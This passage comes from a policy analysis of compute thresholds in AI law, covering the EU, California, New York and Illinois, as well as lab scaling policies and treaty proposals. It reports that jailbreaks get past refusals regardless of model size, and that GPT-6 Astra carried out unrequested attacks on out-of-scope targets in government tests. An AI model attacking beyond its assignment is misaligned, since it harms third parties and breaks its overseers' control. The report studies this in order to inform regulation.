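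Safeguards don't reliably improve with compute either. Ren and colleagues tested models' resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The correlation between compute and resistance ranged from −0.09 to −0.23, too weak to distinguish from zero with about 21 models. Larger models therefore contained more knowledge about weapons but were no harder to jailbreak. Refusals offer even less protection in open-weight models, because users can train them away. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and according to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with offensive cyber tasks.

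Whether an attack succeeds depends on the target's defences as well as the attacker's model. AISI's ranges have no defenders who notice an intrusion and respond. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests that used other language models as defenders. Attacking models succeeded 41 to 100 percent of the time without defenders and 0 to 55 percent with them. In one military scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender kept the attacker from taking over any of 15 machines. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic tests now need active defenders, although such tests cost much more to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

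These results make it hard to set a level of compute at which models become dangerous to society, because whether better models help attackers or defenders more depends on who gets access first and how quickly organisations use them. AISI treats the months between the release of a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI classifies its models' cyber abilities by what they can do, and its two highest levels, High and Critical, don't specify an amount of compute. In the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, a model reaches Critical, the highest level, if it can use tools to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

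In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said Astra was its first model to reach that level. Under these definitions, only evidence about the model's abilities could justify that classification. Astra's training compute was unpublished, so outsiders could not have used it to reach the same conclusion.

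A compute threshold might still have let a regulator require security measures and tests before Astra's training began. If Epoch AI was right to expect GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, Astra's training plan would have exceeded both 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. But GPT-4 also exceeded the lower threshold, and GPT-4.5 probably exceeded both, without reaching the Critical level. A regulator could therefore have used compute to select Astra for examination, but not to tell which of the selected models was dangerous.

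Testing also revealed behaviour that neither a compute total nor a capability level describes. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures combine ability with inclination, because they leave out any model that attempted such an attack but lacked the skill to complete it. To separate the two, evaluators would need to count attempts as well as successes.

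A compute threshold could miss a model at the High level. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security in February 2026, when it gave GPT-5.3-Codex that label as a precaution on release. Four months later, GLM-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex on AISI's short tasks. If GLM-5.2's pre-training was the same as GLM-5's, it took less than 10^25 FLOP. Zhipu AI can't withdraw the model because anyone can download the weights.

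Capability tests are also limited, because models are outgrowing them. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks can't show how much more capable a later model is. AISI is building harder ranges with active defences, which will take time and expert labour.

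## How laws and laboratories have revised the thresholds (2025–2026)

President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, ending its reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences. California, New York and Illinois then each adopted a threshold of 10^26 operations, with no lower threshold for biological models. Evo 2's training compute of 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP is 22 times the order's biological threshold but far below the states' threshold.

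### California's advisers

Governor Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written in response, advised lawmakers not to base thresholds on training compute alone. If they used compute at all, it would probably work best as an easy-to-apply first filter, which is also how Heim and Koessler defend it.

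They repeated the familiar objections that better algorithms would force frequent updates and that a compute total doesn't show how widely people use a model. They added that models for different kinds of data, such as text and images, need very different amounts of compute. They also noted that, over the previous year, developers had been moving compute from training to inference, and that distillation and synthetic data had complicated the accounting. More than 60 people and organisations commented on a draft. Those who discussed compute thresholds disagreed about whether to keep them, but all acknowledged significant flaws.

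Bommasani and colleagues recommended choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt firms with little revenue. One worried about misuse can use test results for the relevant abilities, and one worried about a widely used model failing can count users. They also wanted regulators to be able to replace the measure, since raising or lowering the 10^26 threshold wouldn't help much if training compute stopped tracking capability.

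### One threshold in three states

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, three months after that advice and a year to the day after his veto. The act applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law firm Orrick says in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving compute from pre-training to reasoning training. The heaviest duties apply only to "large frontier developers". According to the National Law Review, these are developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

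New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to JD Supra, that version defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered a smaller model distilled from a frontier model if the smaller model's compute cost more than $5 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment passed in March 2026 replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation, so New York lost the only one of these rules written specifically for distilled models.

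Illinois followed with SB 315, which uses the same compute and revenue figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law | Compute threshold | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10^26 | Count | More than $500 million | January 2026 |
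| RAISE Act (New York) | More than 10^26 | Count | More than $500 million | January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | More than 10^26 | Count, in the engrossed bill | More than $500 million | January 2027 |

The engrossed bill in the last row is the version that the Illinois General Assembly printed after adopting amendments, before the bill became law.

A developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations has fairly light duties unless it is also a large developer. Under the amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, every developer of such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date and intended uses, and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments, including those for models they use only internally. The act defines catastrophic risk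 as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Its main penalty clause applies only to large developers.

New York uses compute mainly to decide who must disclose information, and doesn't prescribe particular safeguards at 10^26 operations. Large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe what they will do when a model reaches them. This is close to the filter that Heim and Koessler proposed, except that the regulated company designs the second stage.

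The revenue test is harder to reconcile with the advice Newsom received. Bommasani and colleagues considered thresholds based on a developer's size generally undesirable, because a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek had shown, while a large company in another industry might only be experimenting with AI. The states avoid the problem with large companies, since revenue matters only once a firm has trained a model above the compute threshold, but the test can still exclude small companies with influential models. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a well-funded start-up could train a covered model long before it earned $500 million a year. In the findings of *California SB 53 September 2025*, the California Legislature (2025) acknowledged that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic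 risk in future and need further legislation.

Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 4 above the threshold and GPT-5 below it. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if it had trained another model above the threshold, as GPT-4.5 probably was. But developers must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, and GPT-5 would not have triggered that duty. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used an estimated 9.7 × 10^24 operations in pre-training, about a tenth of the threshold.

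California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. That first deadline is 15 months after Newsom signed the act. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the signing will take about 2.5 × 10^25 by then. The department can only recommend a change, so any update will come later.

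### How Europe applies its threshold

The European threshold is still 10^25 FLOP, according to *Beyond Training* (September 2026), which also notes that the law imposes no duties based on inference compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains that the European Commission could change the figure through a delegated act, without parliament passing a new law.

The Commission instead issued guidelines in July 2025 on how to apply the figure. A developer adds up all the compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, which the Act's recitals mention. It can estimate the total from the hardware it used and how long it ran, or with the 6ND formula.

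The guidelines also give a lower figure for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's indicative criterion is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or to generate images or video from text. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as roughly the compute needed to train a billion-parameter model on a large amount of data, which the 6ND formula puts at about 17 trillion tokens. Providers of models above this figure have documentation and copyright duties, but the models are presumed to pose systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP.

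Under the guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that can't find out the original total uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. New York sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations, and a person becomes a frontier developer only by using, or intending to use, more compute than that. Neither rule would cover someone who removed a model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning.

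#### Exceptions above and below the line

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by showing that the model's specific characteristics mean it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. It is debatable what the provider would have to prove. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and defines systemic risk separately. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must have both before the stricter duties apply. On this reading, a provider could argue that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, or that the model poses no systemic risk even if it is very capable.

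Arguments about capability should become easier to make over time. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above the threshold. Many of these are no longer among the most advanced, but the presumption still applies to them because the threshold is fixed. The number is Epoch AI's estimate, not a count of models the Commission has classified.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It considers several criteria, only one of which concerns compute. Bommasani and colleagues note that others include benchmark results and reach, which the law presumes to be high if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

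*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP, partly because of the specific kind of data it takes in and produces. This would partly replace the lost American threshold for biology. But the Commission would first have to accept that ESM3 is general-purpose. The model doesn't generate language, images or video, so it fails the indicative criterion in the guidelines, and supporters of the proposal would have to show that it is general enough in some other way.

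Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission still gets its compute figures largely from the companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that no regime has an independent technical way to check that a reported total is accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. This matters most for models near the threshold, such as V4-Pro.

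### What laboratories use as a trigger

For several years, Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test a model. Under the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a model needed a full assessment if its effective compute, in areas relevant to serious risk, was at least four times that of the last model assessed. For example, a model trained with twice the raw compute of the last one assessed, using methods twice as efficient, would meet the fourfold threshold. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods also triggered an assessment.

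Unlike a legal threshold, this trigger depended on how each model compared with the last one Anthropic had tested. The company had to test often enough that a dangerous ability was unlikely to appear between assessments, but it didn't need to know how much compute makes a model dangerous. Using the slope from the corrected Chinchilla fit, a fourfold rise in compute lowers reducible loss by about 22 percent. If raw compute grows fourfold a year and the compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and passes the fourfold mark in a little under seven months. At those rates, the two triggers would have required testing about equally often.

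Anthropic could use effective compute because it knew its own methods and results. A regulator would have had to rely on Anthropic's measurements. For much the same reason, Heim and Koessler advised governments against using the unit.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, instead relies on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of Anthropic's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's plans for safety work. Anterola and colleagues report that version 2.2 listed cyber attacks as a possible danger but left the threshold undecided, and that version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but the policy doesn't commit it to particular safeguards at any level of ability.

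OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have cyber thresholds, but they define them differently. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-protected target. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause severe additional harm. Anterola and colleagues think the two describe roughly the same danger, although a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Only OpenAI has a second level, called Critical. Because the American state laws require large developers to define their own capability thresholds, companies can follow the same law while making different commitments.

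### When each measure becomes available

Bommasani and colleagues compare possible thresholds by when a developer can know the result, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. They warn that letting companies decide whether a rule applies to them can defeat the rule, and cite an earlier AI policy in New York that was followed by widespread "null compliance."

| Measure | When a developer can know it | Main difficulty |
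|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | A weak guide to danger, and outsiders need data-centre records to check it |
| Revenue or staff | Before training | Depends on the company rather than the model |
| Capability tests | During or after training | Results depend on how hard testers try, and each danger needs its own test |
| Number of users | After release | Developers may not know it for models that people can download |
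| Expected harm | After testing and choosing how to release the model | Depends on uncertain estimates of attacks and damage |

Capability tests are the strongest alternative to compute thresholds because outsiders can repeat them, but a test on the finished model comes too late to change how the developer handled its training data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* raises another objection: tests can't cover every risk an advanced model might pose. That is a reason to keep some broader trigger, but not necessarily compute, because the amount of compute used to train a model doesn't show which unknown risks it has either.

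The number of users helps in judging how much damage an ordinary error could do, but it would be a poor way to identify a model that helps one small group build a weapon.

#### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose basing common minimum thresholds for misuse on expected harm, so that a regulator could compare company policies written in incompatible terms. Their result depends heavily on poor data. They put annual global losses from cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, but losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion.

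Suppose a regulator set the limit at $1 billion of added harm a year. Under the central estimate of global cybercrime losses, a model would reach that limit by increasing losses by 0.2 percent. Under the FBI figure, it would have to increase them by 6 percent, 30 times as much. The FBI figure is only a lower bound, but the interval around the global estimate spans a factor of ten. The $1 billion in the state laws isn't directly comparable because it refers to property damage from one incident.

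For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the usual pace of AI progress and treating a model that clearly breaks the trend as having crossed the threshold, without estimating harm. This method uses evidence that developers already collect, but a break in the trend becomes visible only after the model, or the work it has accelerated, exists.

#### Combining measures

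Adding a second condition to a compute threshold narrows a rule if both conditions must be met and widens it if either is enough. The American state laws impose their heaviest duties only on developers that meet both a compute and a revenue condition. The EU covers models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as well as models that the Commission designates for other reasons. If a compute threshold and a capability test each identified 80 percent of dangerous models, and their errors were independent, a rule requiring both would cover 64 percent of those models and a rule requiring either would cover 96 percent.

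A rule that covers more of the dangerous models also covers more harmless ones, and someone has to test the models below the compute threshold. The EU limits this work by letting experts flag particular models. That should catch a well-known small model such as ESM3, but probably not one that nobody outside the company has examined. The narrower American rule makes more sense if its purpose is to spare small companies paperwork, a legitimate aim that has little to do with danger.

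### Much lower limits in treaty proposals

Some proposed treaties would ban training above a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give numerical thresholds. Two would ban training above 10^27 FLOP and require licensing or monitoring from 10^25. Another would set the ban at 10^25, and the strictest, from MIRI, would set it at 10^24.

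The MIRI proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would also require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that the upper limit should be low because nobody knows how much compute would produce a catastrophically dangerous model, and a limit set too high could end in human extinction. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable by the time any treaty takes effect. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely would give more weight to the useful models that a limit of 10^24 would rule out, including successors to many of today's open models.

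The proposal regulates compute because rival governments could verify it. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, made in a few factories and housed in large data centres. Inspectors could track the chips and monitor their use, whereas a state could run a capability test in secret or misreport its results. Outside monitored facilities, the proposal would limit each cluster to the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a cluster would take about five years to reach the ban's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but only about 18 days to reach 10^22, where monitoring is supposed to start. The limit on cluster size would therefore do much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the monitoring rule.

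In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, also at MIRI, explains why the proposal focuses on training. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch very small clusters, and no country could easily prove to another that it had deleted every copy of the weights.

Barnett also describes how the limit could fail. Twenty permitted clusters training one model together over the internet could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months, if they lost no efficiency from working remotely. Algorithmic progress is harder to stop, because researchers can't be made to forget a better method. At the estimated rates of 3× to 60× a year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would come within a limit of 10^24 in between seven months and a little over two years. The MIRI proposal therefore restricts research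 into better algorithms as well as training, but research is much harder for a government to inspect than a data center.
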